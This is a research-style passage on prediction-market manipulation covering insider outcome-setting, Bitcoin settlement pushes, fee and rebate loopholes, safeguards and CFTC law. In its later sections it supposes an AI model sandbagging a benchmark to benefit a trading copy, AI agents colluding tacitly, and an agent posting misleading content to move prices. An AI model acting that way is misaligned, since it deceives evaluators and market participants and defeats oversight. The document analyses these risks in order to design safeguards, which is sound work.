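Release markets usually resolve on whether something happens by a given date. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts of this form. This is unsurprising, because a date is a simple fact that dozens of employees may know. Some of them can also change it. If an employee bets on a release by the 13th and it happens on the 11th, the trading record looks the same whether the employee knew the date or helped bring it forward.

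### Traders who decide the result

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) introduced a model of a market whose traders can influence the outcome. Chakraborty and Das developed the model further in *Trading On A Rigged Game*. Alice and Bob each see a private bit, as in the two-bit market, but each also casts a vote of 0 or 1. The contract pays the average of the two votes, so it is worth $0, $0.50 or $1. A vote stands for any action that affects the event. In a market on a product's release date, the private bit could be whether an engineer can finish on time, and the vote could be whether the engineer does.

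The price starts at 0.50. Alice trades once, Bob may then trade once, and both vote at the end. With probability π, Bob doesn't trade and votes honestly, meaning his vote matches his private bit. If he trades, he votes whichever way earns him the most. Alice always trades and votes for profit.

If Alice raises the price, she will vote 1, because a higher average vote then earns her more. Bob can infer her vote, so he knows the final result once he chooses his own. He can vote 1 and move the price to 1, or vote 0 and move it to 0.50, and either way he makes a guaranteed profit. The table gives his profit in an LMSR market with b = 100.

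| Price Alice leaves | Bob's profit if he also votes 1 | Bob's profit if he votes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | $35.7 | $8.7 |
| 0.80 | $22.3 | $22.3 |
| 0.90 | $10.5 | $51.1 |

If Alice moves the price to 0.90, Bob votes against her, the contract pays 50 cents, and she loses $51.1. The highest price she can safely set is 0.80, where Bob is just willing to vote with her. Alice then makes $47.0 and Bob makes $22.3, which together equal the market maker's maximum possible loss of $69.3. Alice could also move the price down to 0.20 and vote 0, which works the same way.

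This gives two types of equilibrium. In the collusive type, Alice sets the price at 0.20 or 0.80 however strong her evidence is, and Bob joins her if he trades. Her choice of side reveals only which bit she thinks Bob is more likely to hold. In the informative type, Alice sets the price at her real expectation of the average vote, so an observer can usually work out her private bit from the price.

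The equilibrium is informative if π, the probability that Bob stays out of the market, is above a crossover value and collusive if it is below. Suppose the two bits are independent clues to the same underlying fact, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The crossover is 0.83 if each clue is right 60% of the time and 0.96 if each is right 90% of the time. The equilibrium is therefore informative only if Bob trades less than about 17% of the time in the first case and 4% in the second. Under the LMSR, the crossover never falls below 0.80, so a chance of more than 20% that Bob will trade is always enough for collusion.

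In the collusive equilibrium, the final price is exactly right whenever Bob trades, because he and Alice act to make the outcome match it. Such a market would have an excellent forecasting record but reveal almost nothing about whether the product was ready. Alice and Bob need no messages or prior agreement, since Bob can infer everything he needs from Alice's price. Two learned agents that can influence the same event could coordinate this way if they could reason it through or had enough practice.

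The model makes manipulation easy in some respects. Dishonest voting carries no penalty, while a real engineer who delays a product risks a bonus or a job. Alice and Bob also fully control the result between them. Chakraborty and Das focus on two people because anyone with a small influence has little reason to manipulate. They sketch a version with extra voters who never trade and expect it to have the same two types of equilibrium. In their example, though, Bob's decision to go along with Alice depends on his private bit, so his trade reveals it even when Alice's price doesn't.

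### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

The clearest evidence of outcome manipulation comes from a market whose outcome traders can influence by trading Bitcoin. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by David Dai and Ruizhe Jia of Stanford University and Shihao Yu of Singapore Management University, examines the five-minute contracts that Polymarket launched on 12 February 2026. Each pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of the five minutes is at or above its price at the start. An outside service supplied the settlement price by combining prices from many exchanges at a single instant.

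Suppose a trader holds 10,000 shares in "Up", and with ten seconds left the chance of Up is 50%. If buying Bitcoin raises that chance to 80%, the shares gain $3,000 in expected value. The purchase is worthwhile if buying and reselling the Bitcoin costs less than that. It doesn't matter to the trader if the price falls back a moment later, because the contract has already paid.

After the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each settlement. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of contracts that were still close to even, where moving the price could decide the result, as in the rest. About a quarter of the price move in those close contracts reversed within ten seconds of settlement, whereas genuine news would have moved the price permanently.

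The researchers then classed the tenth of contracts with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. These were more common overnight and at weekends, when it takes less money to move Bitcoin's price. Among them, when the market had given one side a 90% to 100% chance and the late trading went against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal contracts. But genuine late news would also cause heavy trading and make the favourite lose, so some of the 1,600 may not have been manipulated. The timing of the launch and the price reversals are better evidence of manipulation.

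These orders do not look much like hedging, the obvious innocent explanation. A market maker who has sold Up shares might buy Bitcoin to cover the risk, but would tend to build up the hedge over the five minutes, whereas these orders came in a burst at the end. Pushes also overturned results when one side was almost certain to win. At that point a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the contract's value, so there is little to hedge.

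In two months, 821 of about 243,000 wallets made $8.2 million on the manipulated contracts, an average of about $10,000 each. Retail traders lost $7.6 million on those contracts and market makers lost $0.6 million, although the market makers earned $3.1 million on normal contracts. The researchers identified the 821 wallets by their gains on the manipulated contracts, so those gains don't prove that these wallets carried out the manipulation. The wallets broke even on normal contracts, but a group of lucky traders might have done the same.

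In the study's model, ordinary buyers lose even when they buy at the same price as the manipulator. Once someone has bought Up shares, Bitcoin dealers suspect that a late purchase of Bitcoin is an attempt to push up the price, so they raise their price less in response. That makes Up slightly less likely to win. Only the manipulator can make up for this, by buying Bitcoin late. The final Bitcoin price also carries less information, because fewer of the late orders come from informed traders.

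Hanson and Oprea's argument doesn't apply here, because the contract's price ends up correct. The Bitcoin price used to settle the contract is false, and it needs to stay wrong for only an instant. The pattern was largely absent from Polymarket's 15-minute contracts, and it mostly disappeared from the five-minute contracts after Polymarket began settling them on an averaged price.

A short script could push the price, but a reinforcement learner that traded both Bitcoin and these contracts could also discover the strategy by itself. It could try every five minutes and would get its reward a few seconds after each attempt.

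### When an AI system or its maker trades on the system

None of these studies covered a prediction market about an AI system in which that system or its developer also traded, so what follows is inference.

If a market is on whether a large AI developer will release a model by the end of the month, the developer is unlikely to change its plans to win a bet, because the reported winnings on such markets are tiny compared with its revenue. But the same sums could tempt an employee. They could also influence an agent that worked on the release and had learned to maximise trading profit, because it would not consider the harm from a delay unless its training had included that harm.

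A release is also easier to stop than to bring about. Chakraborty and Das's model averages the votes, but a product usually needs every part to be ready, so one person or agent can hold it up alone. The reward for a delay is greatest when traders are most confident that the release will happen on time. If Yes costs 90 cents and No costs 10, then $1,000 spent on No pays $10,000 if the release slips. At even odds it would pay only $2,000.

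If traders are betting on whether a model will score at least 80% on a test, the developer, the copy of the model that takes the test and whoever runs the test could each influence the result in a different way.

The developer can favour Yes by training the model on similar questions, or just by choosing which result to report. If the model has a 79% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, it will score at least 80% in about 31% of attempts. Running the test three times and reporting the best score raises the chance to about 67%. As with Bitcoin, a small change matters most when the result is close to the threshold.

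The model itself could make No more likely by failing the test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Even if a trading copy held No shares, the copy that takes the test would have to know about the bet, or infer it from the market price, and act for the benefit of the account that holds the shares. A copy that knows nothing about the market is like Bob when he stays out of the market and votes honestly. Keeping the tested copy away from the market, and from any web search that would show it the price, therefore protects both the test and the forecast.

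If that separation failed, the failure would not be visible in the price. A trading agent could buy No, the tested copy could fail, and the market would appear to have predicted the result correctly. Anyone who relied on the price or the score would underestimate the system's abilities.

The wording of the question determines who can force the answer. If a contract asks whether one company's model will pass a test by a certain date, that company can force either Yes or No. If it asks whether any company's model will pass by the end of the year, a single developer can still force Yes, but forcing No is much harder because every developer would have to fail.

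## Market rules that raise the cost of manipulation

A platform can word its questions carefully and set its fees, trading limits and settlement rules without knowing who will trade. Aldridge recounts a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder that suggests that market rules can have a large effect on their own. Programs that bid at random but were barred from loss-making trades captured nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as people did, while random programs without the ban did not. But those programs did not try to get around the rule, and a learned agent might.

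### Fees, and the rebates that undo them

While Polymarket charged no fees, false volume cost almost nothing. The network of 1,028 wallets that Sirolly and colleagues found lost about $1.26 per million dollars traded. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, date the introduction of fees to January 2026 for cryptocurrency markets, February for sports and March for most others. Only the taker pays, meaning the trader whose order fills immediately against a standing offer. The maker, who posted the offer, pays nothing. Under the rules that Polymarket applied until 20 November 2026,

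fee = C × rate × p × (1 − p)

where C is the number of shares and p is their price. The rate was 0.07 for cryptocurrency, 0.05 for sports, 0.04 for politics and zero for geopolitics.

Suppose someone with two accounts passes shares back and forth in a politics market. At 50 cents a share, $1 million buys 2 million shares, and the fee of one cent a share comes to $20,000. The cost is very different at other prices. The last column uses Polymarket's standard volume figure, which counts every share as a dollar.

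| Share price | Fee per $1 million spent | Fee per $1 million of standard volume |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 5 cents | $38,000 | $1,900 |
| 0.1 cents | $39,960 | $40 |
| 99.9 cents | $40 | $40 |

A wash trader can therefore fake a million dollars of either kind of volume for $40 by choosing shares almost certain to win or lose. Wash traders liked such shares even before there were fees. The two wallets in the Pennsylvania market traded at 98.3 cents, and the fees on their 656,000 shares would have been about $440 at the politics rate. A flat charge of a tenth of a cent per share would raise the minimum fee to $1,000 per million shares, but it would also double the cost of buying a share priced at a tenth of a cent.

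Rebates reduce the cost that fees impose on wash trading. Polymarket's *Taker Rebate Program*, which began on 28 May 2026, returned between 3% and 50% of takers' fees, depending on their recent volume, and paid one-time bonuses of up to $25,000. The program alone was hard to profit from, because reaching the top tier through politics markets took about $308,000 in fees, of which rebates and bonuses returned at most $150,000. But a wash trader who had reached that tier and traded between two accounts got half of each later fee back in the taker account. Makers in politics markets shared another 25% of the fees, which could go to the trader's other account. With both rebates, the net cost of $1 million of trading at a contract price of 50 cents fell from $20,000 to $5,000. If traders expected a reward worth 1% of their volume, such as a free token, that $10,000 would be half the full fee but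 twice the reduced cost.

Some rebates have cancelled the fee. Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program* returned 100% of taker fees in its first days, 9 to 11 January 2026, before dropping to 20%. Under its *Trading Fee Schedule* as of April 2026, Polymarket US, the company's separate American exchange, charged takers 0.10% and paid makers the same 0.10%, so anyone on both sides of a trade paid nothing. The newer tiers in Polymarket's *Maker Rebates* start at $200,000 of volume in 30 days, and a maker in the fourth tier gets back 15% of the fees. Polymarket can withhold taker rebates only for wash trading that it detects. Traders can also abuse payments for posting offers, and *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026) traced $13,398 of these rewards to 1,567 addresses that attackers had used.

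The measured effect of the fees is small. Qin and Yang compared markets before and after fees reached their category and found that the wash-trading share fell by 0.036 percentage points. For comparison, Dubach used a different measure and put the share at 0.97% in the median market in March 2026. Qin and Yang detected wash trading by looking for closed loops of up to five trades, but they had not checked this method against confirmed cases. They also warn that their standard errors are probably too small. Wash trading had risen and fallen sharply before Polymarket charged any fees, so a small drop is harder to attribute to the fees.

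The same comparison gives an increase of 0.8 cents in trading spreads. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's yearly medians, which rose only from 0.67 cents in 2025 to 0.78 in early 2026. Some increase is plausible, since market makers need a wider spread if fees drive away casual traders and leave mostly informed ones.

Fees do little against price manipulation because the traders who correct the price pay them too. If an LMSR market charged the politics fee, a trader would pay 0.04 × b × the change in price. With b = 100, correcting a 20-point distortion would cost $0.80 in fees for an expected reward of $8.70, while correcting a five-point distortion would cost $0.20 for an expected reward of $0.50. The fee is proportional to the distortion and the reward is roughly proportional to its square, so fees discourage traders most from correcting small distortions.

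An agent trained on its net income should respond to fees at least as reliably as a person, but it should also find the prices where fees are low, the rebates and the categories with no fees. Fan and colleagues flagged 13.8% of shares as likely wash trades in a set of markets mostly about geopolitical conflicts, a category in which Polymarket charges no fees.

### Deeper markets and limits on positions

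Both the cost of moving an LMSR price and the organiser's maximum loss are proportional to the liquidity parameter b, so making manipulation more expensive also increases the amount the organiser could lose. For a manipulator to lose $100,000 on average by pushing the price in a yes/no market from 0.50 to 0.70 when the true probability is 0.50, the organiser has to risk about $795,000. This may be worthwhile for an important question, but few organisers could afford it for thousands of questions.

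The manipulator loses that money only if somebody corrects the price. A larger b increases the reward for correcting it, but also the money needed to do so. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, other traders undid 25% of the shock within a week across all markets, and 37% in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 traders each. If most traders were copies of one model that shared the manipulator's error, none of them would see a need to correct the price, even with the bigger reward from a larger b. An insider's profit also grows in proportion to b.

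Depth in an order book can disappear when it is most needed. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* reports that in the final ten seconds of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, offers near the contract's current price were about 64% smaller when the odds were close to even than in other contracts. Market makers had good reason to withdraw, since anyone buying from them might be about to push Bitcoin's price. Polymarket pays makers for filled orders, but this doesn't oblige them to keep their offers in the book.

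Position limits directly restrain a wealthy trader. Under Smart and colleagues' formula, a limit that cuts a biased trader's share of the money from 40% to 10% removes three-quarters of the price error.

A limit on shares per account also restricts honest traders who know the price is wrong. With b = 100 and a limit of 20 shares, a manipulator who evades the limit with five accounts can still push an LMSR price from 0.50 to 0.70, but an honest trader with one account can bring it back only to 0.66. The limit reduces the expected reward for knowing the true probability from $8.7 to $3.6, so fewer people will bother to find it out.

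This arithmetic is the same for a person and a program, but a program can evade the limit more easily. An operator can run the same agent in hundreds of accounts, so the effectiveness of a position limit depends on the platform's identity checks.

### Settling on an average

Settling on an average price is a remedy for outcome manipulation, and at least for contracts on asset prices, it is the best-tested remedy for any threat here. Until August 2026, Polymarket settled its five-minute Bitcoin contracts on the price at a single instant, so a trader who needed Bitcoin to be $30 higher had to move the price only for that instant. With a 60-second average, the trader would have to keep the price $30 higher for the whole minute while other traders sell, or raise it by $180 for the last ten seconds.

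According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Polymarket announced the change on 30 July 2026, two weeks after Bloomberg reported the study's findings. It began averaging over 30 seconds on 7 August and lengthened the window to 60 seconds a week later. In the 79 days before the switch, the study's rule identified 921 wallets as manipulators, with a combined profit of $7.4 million on manipulated contracts. In an equally long period afterwards, the same wallets made $8,000.

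That comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat. The researchers chose the wallets because they had been profitable, so some of the profit would probably have disappeared anyway, and a manipulator could also have moved to a new wallet. Two other results don't have these problems. After the switch, late pushes against the favoured side succeeded no more often than the underdog won in normal contracts. And if manipulators had spread their purchases across the averaging window, Bitcoin orders would have concentrated there when a contract was close to even, but they didn't.

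A longer contract helps for a different reason. Bitcoin usually moves further in fifteen minutes than in five, so fewer contracts end close enough to even for a small push to decide them. If its typical move grows with the square root of time, close finishes should be about 40% rarer. The observed difference in late order flow was larger, with a rise of about 7% at the end of the fifteen-minute contracts and 50% at the end of the five-minute ones.

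Averaging works as long as pushing the price costs more than the bet pays, whoever is doing the pushing. A reinforcement learner might spread its orders better than the traders in the study did, but it would still have to pay for them. The protection could weaken if bets grew much larger while the window stayed the same. Fees are a poor substitute for averaging, since the five-minute contracts carried taker fees from their launch and manipulation was still widespread. On 10,000 shares at even odds, a fee of about $160 did little to discourage a push worth $3,000.

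Most questions, such as whether a company releases a product or who wins an election, don't settle on a number that can be averaged. A contract on an AI model's test score is an exception. In the earlier example, a model that answers 79% of questions correctly had a 67% chance of reaching 80% if its developer could report the best of three runs. Settling on the average of all three would cut that chance to about 18%.

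Readers can also average the market price over time. The October 2004 attack on George W. Bush's contract lasted about six minutes and would have shifted a 24-hour average by roughly a tenth of a point. Averaging works only if other traders correct the price soon. On Manifold, where three-quarters of the shock remained after a week, a daily average would have been almost as wrong as the latest price.

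### Batch auctions and delays

Suppose news raises an event's probability from 50% to 70% while a market maker's offer to sell at 51 cents is still open. In a continuous order book, the fastest bot buys those shares and the market maker takes the loss. A batch auction collects orders for a short interval and fills them all at one price. Several bots that have seen the news must outbid one another, which should push the price close to 70 cents. Aldridge also describes a simpler measure, the delay of 350 millionths of a second that the American stock exchange IEX applies to all incoming orders.

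Batching prevents new prices from forming between auctions. Aldridge cites a study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which moved from frequent batches to continuous trading in 2020. After the change, trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, while price accuracy changed little for large ones. Thinly traded prediction markets resemble the smaller companies in this respect. One-minute batches would delay the price's response to news by 30 seconds on average, which hardly matters in an election market that runs for months, but in a five-minute Bitcoin market the interval would be a fifth of the contract's life.

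Batch auctions could make wash trading riskier. If other traders bid for shares in the same auction and the exchange divides the shares in proportion to order size, two linked accounts can't be sure of trading with each other. They can still be sure of it in a market with no other traders.

Batching protects against faster traders only if the bots compete with each other. If a few trained agents met in every batch and had learned to bid low, they would keep the profit that competition should have given to the market maker. Batching also doesn't protect against a trader who has information that no one else has. The account that bet on the strike on Iran placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, and no practical batch interval would have affected it.

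Polymarket introduced fees to discourage fast traders from exploiting delayed prices. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* reports that the fees in the fifteen-minute markets reach about 3.15% on 50-cent contracts, more than the typical profit from exploiting a delay. The fees don't slow anyone's trades, but slower traders who aren't exploiting delays also pay them.

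### An outside source of probabilities

Traders who can look up another forecast have less need to trust the market price. This may be why prices in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment recovered better when the same question was on Metaculus. Only about 76 of the 817 markets had a matching Metaculus question, so the evidence is weak. Questions on Metaculus may also attract better-informed traders.

Learned agents should make an outside forecast more useful, because a program can compare it with the price every few seconds at almost no cost. But the forecast has to be independent. If the forecasters consult the same language models as the agents, the forecast and the price will agree even when both are wrong.

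The outside source also becomes a target. If agents with 30% of the money adopted its forecast, anyone who could move that forecast by 20 points would move the price by at least 6 cents without making a trade. Submitting a forecast usually costs nothing, so the attack might be cheaper than manipulating the market directly. Agents that used several sources and ignored extreme forecasts would be harder to mislead.

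### Mixing models and capping their shares

Variety among AI traders may make manipulation harder. If models make different mistakes, one agent can profit from another's error, so a manipulator can't rely on all of them to miss the same false price. Agents that learn and plan differently may also find it harder to collude.

Begin and colleagues found that agents from different model families made less similar errors than agents from the same family. They suggest that platforms monitor the effective number of traders and consider disclosing which models the agents use. But the error correlations they found, 0.68 within a family and 0.40 between families, imply that capping each family's share could achieve little. With a very large number of equally funded agents, the effective number is 1.5 for one family, 1.9 for two equal families, 2.1 for four and 2.3 for ten. It cannot exceed 2.5, because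 even agents from different families are wrong on many of the same questions.

A cap on the share of money held by agents from one model family could limit the damage from one model's failure. If a false story leads every agent in a family to overestimate an event's probability by 25 percentage points, and the family holds 60% of the money, the price rises by at least 15 cents. With a cap of 25%, the minimum rise is about 6 cents. But the cap would also keep out money when the model was right, and if agents in every family made the same error, the price would be just as wrong as without the cap.

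The market already pays for variety in models to some extent. If every agent puts the chance at 68% when it is really 50%, a trader whose model gives 50% can expect to earn about $6.90 in an LMSR market with b = 100. But operators don't know in advance which model will be right, so most will probably choose the one with the best overall record, and the variety disappears if they all choose the same one.

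The evidence on collusion is about shops rather than prediction markets. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing game, a language model paired with a Q-learner colluded much less than two language models did, and the mark-up was only 2% if the Q-learner stopped learning after training. Their explanation is that Q-learners can't interpret the price signals that language models use to try to cooperate.

A mixture of models that protects against shared errors may still not prevent collusion. Differences in algorithm, patience or data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size hardly did. Two language models with different training data could make different forecasting errors and still cooperate smoothly. Mixing models may also do little to reduce collusion at present, since none of the language models that Tran and Yu tested without special training colluded as traders.

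Variety among agents would not protect a market against shared errors if all the agents read the same false story, or if the most capable models became even more alike. Kim and colleagues found that these models already make more similar mistakes than less capable ones do. Agents that appear different could also be versions of the same underlying model. A platform can't confidently detect this from their trades, so it would have to rely on what operators disclose.

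### Prices with and without bots

A platform could publish a second price that leaves out bot trades. Removing those trades doesn't show how people would have traded without the bots, though readers might treat the second price as the human forecast.

Suppose an LMSR market with b = 100 starts at 0.50. Human traders think the event has a 60% chance, and agents think it has a 50% chance. The agents spend their whole budget on 60 No shares, and the human traders buy Yes until the price reaches 0.60, which takes 100.5 shares in total. If the platform then recalculated the price without the agents' shares, it would get 0.73, although neither group thinks the event is that likely.

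In a market with an order book, publishing a separate price for the latest trade between two people would do little to reveal the bots' influence. Those people would have seen the bots' offers and wouldn't have accepted a much worse price from each other, so the separate price would be close to the main published price even if bots were responsible for both.

Labels also give manipulators a reason to disguise their agents. Bitquery's test flags wallets that trade around the clock, so an agent that stopped for an hour each day would pass as a person. Its trades would then count towards the price that readers trusted most. Publishing volume with and without bots would be more useful, because volume can be divided between groups without guessing how people would have traded. However, it would depend on the same labels.

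### Which safeguards carry over

The table covers four threats: price manipulation, false volume, misuse of private information (including bluffing, waiting and collusion among informed traders) and outcome manipulation. "Transfers" means the safeguard should work about as well against learned agents as against people, and "If" introduces a condition. "Fails" means the safeguard gives little or no protection against a threat, even if it was never meant to stop that threat. The table also includes discounting later trades in scoring-rule markets, which reduces the reward for waiting. Most of the ratings are inferences, because only fees and averaged settlement have been measured on a large hybrid market.

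| Safeguard | Price manipulation | False volume | Private information | Outcome manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading fees | Fails | If fees exceed rebates and rewards at every price | Fails | Fails |
| Deeper liquidity | If well-funded traders recognise the false price | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Position limits | If owners can't split accounts | Fails | If owners can't split accounts | If owners can't split accounts |
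| Longer or averaged settlement | Fails | Fails | Fails | Transfers, for contracts on asset prices |
| Averaging the published price | If others correct it soon | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Batch auctions or delays | Fails | If strangers trade in the same batch | If several competing traders have the news | Fails |
| Outside probabilities | If the source is independent and hard to manipulate | Fails | Fails | Fails |
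| Mixed model families | If their errors and evidence differ | Fails | If they also differ in algorithm, patience or data | Fails |
| Cap on one model's share | If the platform can identify models | Fails | If the cap leaves enough independent competitors | Fails |
| Figures with and without bots | Fails | If bots can't pass as people | Fails | Fails |
| Discounting later trades | Fails | Fails | If little news arrives late | Fails |

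## Identifying traders and assigning responsibility

Position limits and caps on one model's share work only if the platform knows who owns each account, who controls it and what software trades through it. To punish manipulation, a regulator usually also has to prove what somebody intended, which is hard when an agent learned the conduct in training.

### Identity checks and linked accounts

An identity check ties each account to the verified name of a person or company. A final US rule will require exchanges to collect identity data on traders in event contracts from 29 January 2027, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*.

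Identity checks are useful even if some traders evade them. One group of suspected wash traders on Polymarket used 109,142 wallets and lost only $64,160. Having to rent a verified identity for each wallet at $10 would have raised the group's costs to more than $1.1 million.

A self-trade block stops an account from trading with itself. If an account has a standing offer to sell at 60 cents and then sends an order to buy at 60 cents, the exchange cancels one of the two orders. An exchange that knows who owns each account can extend the block to all of an owner's accounts. The block has no effect in a market that uses a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), because every trade is with an automated market maker rather than another trader.

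| Who is behind the accounts | What an identity check reveals | Does a self-trade block help? | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner with two accounts in the same name | One owner | Yes, if it covers both accounts | Nothing |
| One owner using friends' names | Several owners | No | The real owner |
| Many owners, each running the same model | Many owners | No, and it shouldn't | The errors the agents share |
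| Many customers of one trading service | Many owners | No | The firm that makes every decision |

Trading services are a difficult case because every account is in a real customer's name. If a service trades for 1,000 customers who may each hold at most 20 shares, it can buy 20,000 shares, enough to move an LMSR price from 0.50 to 0.70 even if the liquidity parameter b is 23,000. The CFTC addresses this problem in its position limits on farm, metal and energy futures by adding together the positions in accounts whose trading one person controls. A prediction market could do the same for a trading service. Adding together the accounts of a thousand operators who use one developer's model with their own instructions would be harder to justify, since the developer doesn't place their orders.

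Exchanges can also look for accounts that share a device, a bank account or a trading pattern. The Columbia team linked 1,028 wallets through direct transfers of money between them. Similar trading is much weaker evidence of a common owner when unrelated owners run the same model. Suppose 1% of all pairs of accounts have a common owner, and 90% of those pairs trade alike. If 1% of unrelated pairs also trade alike, a pair that trades alike has a 48% chance of having a common owner. If shared models raise the proportion of unrelated pairs that trade alike to 20%, that chance falls to 4%. An owner can also try to hide a link by giving each agent a different model and adding random delays.

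### Registering agents and naming their models

Platforms could require operators to declare their AI agents. Each agent's orders would carry an identifier, and the platform would keep a record of the agent's operator and the model behind it. Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms consider disclosing the models behind agents. Manifold's optional bot label is a small step toward this.

The European Union has had a similar requirement for its financial exchanges since 2018. Its MiFID II directive requires trading firms to flag orders generated by an algorithm and identify the algorithm. In the United States, the CFTC proposed Regulation AT in 2015, which would have required some automated trading firms to register and keep their source code available to the government. Firms objected to exposing valuable secrets, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020.

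The source code of a language-model agent might reveal little about its behaviour. It could be a short loop that sends the latest prices to a model and places whatever orders the model returns. The agent's behaviour depends on the model's weights, the operator's instructions and the data the agent reads. An investigator would need a record of all three, and preferably a copy of the agent to run.

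With a reliable register of the model each agent uses, an exchange could tell whether accounts trade alike because they share an owner or because they share a model. It could also suspend the agents using a model if someone found a serious flaw in it. But an operator could misreport which model an agent uses.

Public disclosure would also help manipulators. Someone who knew that agents running on one model held 60% of the money in a market could look for false stories that mislead that model. Exchanges could keep the declarations private and publish each model's share only after the market settles, but anyone relying on the forecast would find out too late that most of it came from one model.

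### What US law requires

In a February 2026 advisory, the CFTC reminded traders that it can police event contracts on the exchanges it regulates. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* lists offences from the advisory, including misappropriating confidential information, wash sales, disruptive trading, fraud and manipulation. Most of these offences require proof of a state of mind.

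| Offence | What the CFTC generally has to prove | Possible gap if an agent learned the conduct by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Price manipulation | The trader could influence the price, caused an artificial price and specifically intended to | Nobody intended it |
| Manipulation by deception | The trader deceived others intentionally or recklessly | The operator saw no obvious risk |
| Wash trading | The trades cancelled out, and the trader meant to avoid a genuine bet | The operator didn't know that the agents would trade with each other |
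| Insider trading | The trader used confidential information in breach of a duty | The operator didn't know where the agent's estimate came from |

Price manipulation is hard to prove even against people. In 2018 a federal judge rejected the CFTC's case against the trading firm DRW, which had placed bids for a contract during the daily period when its settlement price was set. DRW stood to gain from a higher settlement price, but it also believed the contract was worth more than others were paying, and the CFTC failed to show that the prices were artificial.

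The CFTC's Rule 180.1 is broader because recklessness is enough and the CFTC doesn't have to show an artificial price. To count as reckless, a trader must have faced a danger so obvious that they were almost certainly aware of it. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) summarizes the rule as covering "any device, scheme, or artifice to defraud", including the misuse of confidential information in breach of a duty to its source.

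JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* points out that Rule 180.1 does not expressly prohibit insider trading, because commodity markets have always relied on informed traders. For example, a farmer whose crop has failed may buy wheat futures before anyone else knows. Trading on an employer's secret is different because it breaches a duty. Federal employees face a separate ban on trading on confidential government information.

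Trading with direct or indirect influence over the outcome may also break an exchange's rules or amount to fraud under federal law, according to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users*. The CFTC brought such a case against George Santos, a former congressman, over contracts on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. Between 12 and 25 February, Santos traded the contracts while posting on social media about whether he planned to go, according to Foley's *CFTC enforcement brings another event contracts case* (2026). He settled without admitting wrongdoing.

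Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* notes that a manipulation case requires some activity designed to influence the event, whereas some exchanges prohibit anyone who could influence the event from trading at all. Such a rule is therefore much easier to apply when nobody can establish a motive.

### Conduct that nobody asked for

Suppose an operator lets one agent manage both a trading account and a social media account. The agent learns that it can lower the price of Yes contracts on whether the operator will attend an event by posting that the operator might miss it. It makes such a post, buys Yes, and then posts that the operator will attend after all. The operator asked only for profit and never suggested the posts. The following analysis applies the legal tests to this example without relying on any decided case.

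The Commodity Exchange Act treats what an employee or other agent does within the scope of the job as the employer's act. But an agent in this legal sense is a person or company, not software. A court that treated the software as a tool would have to look for intent or recklessness in the operator.

An operator who tested the agent thoroughly and saw nothing unusual probably neither intended the manipulation nor acted recklessly. If the tests showed the agent publishing misleading posts and the operator launched it anyway, that looks reckless. If the exchange warns the operator, who then leaves the agent running to collect more profits, intent becomes much easier to argue. The law is therefore better suited to stopping repeated manipulation than to punishing the first instance.

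This gives operators a reason not to test their agents, since without test results there is no evidence that they knew about the danger. Liability for recklessness only partly removes this incentive, because an untested agent may not be obviously dangerous.

In a wash-trading case, the agents' reward would be important evidence. If an operator trained two agents to collect payments for trading volume and gave each an account, trades between them were easy to foresee. If the operator rewarded them only for profit, they might still trade with each other because their forecasts differed. For example, if one agent put the chance of an event at 55% and the other at 65%, both would expect to profit from a trade at 60 cents. The trade would leave the operator's overall position unchanged, but neither agent would be trying to create false volume.

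Insider trading raises a different problem, because the party that breaches a duty may not be the one that trades. A developer might train a model on a customer's confidential files, after which the model gives a higher probability that the customer will merge with a rival. The developer owes the customer a duty, which it could have breached without trading. The operator who trades on the estimate may not know that the files exist, and could have traded without breaching any duty.

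### Operator, developer or exchange

The operator is the most obvious party to hold responsible, because the operator chooses the agent's goal, gives it money and keeps the profits. But some operators have neither the skill to test an agent nor the money to compensate anyone it harms.

A developer can often fix a flaw more cheaply than operators can. If a safeguard costs a developer $50,000 to add to a model, and each of 1,000 operators would otherwise have to spend $500 to add their own, fixing the model saves $450,000. However, a developer usually can't see how customers instruct their agents, and it can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Under current US law, liability for helping someone else commit an offence generally requires knowledge and intent, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model would rarely be liable. A firm that sells a finished trading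 agent and takes a share of its profits has much more control and looks more like an operator.

The exchange can see every order and suspend an account within seconds. JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* describes regulated exchanges as front-line regulators, which must oversee their markets and list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". But exchanges earn fees from trading, so strict enforcement can cost them money. A private party who sues an exchange for failing to enforce its rules must also show bad faith.

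An exchange has a further conflict of interest if its owner also owns a firm that trades there. Davis Polk's *Vertical integrity CFTC proposes market participant affiliation rules* explains that on 30 July 2026 the CFTC proposed standards for corporate groups that own both, citing the growth of such groups in prediction markets and digital assets. The same conflict would arise if an exchange's sister company supplied the trading agents.

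The best arrangement probably holds each party responsible for what it can control. Operators would answer for their goals and accounts, developers for flaws they knew about or could easily have found, and exchanges for patterns visible in their own records.

### Judging effects instead of intent

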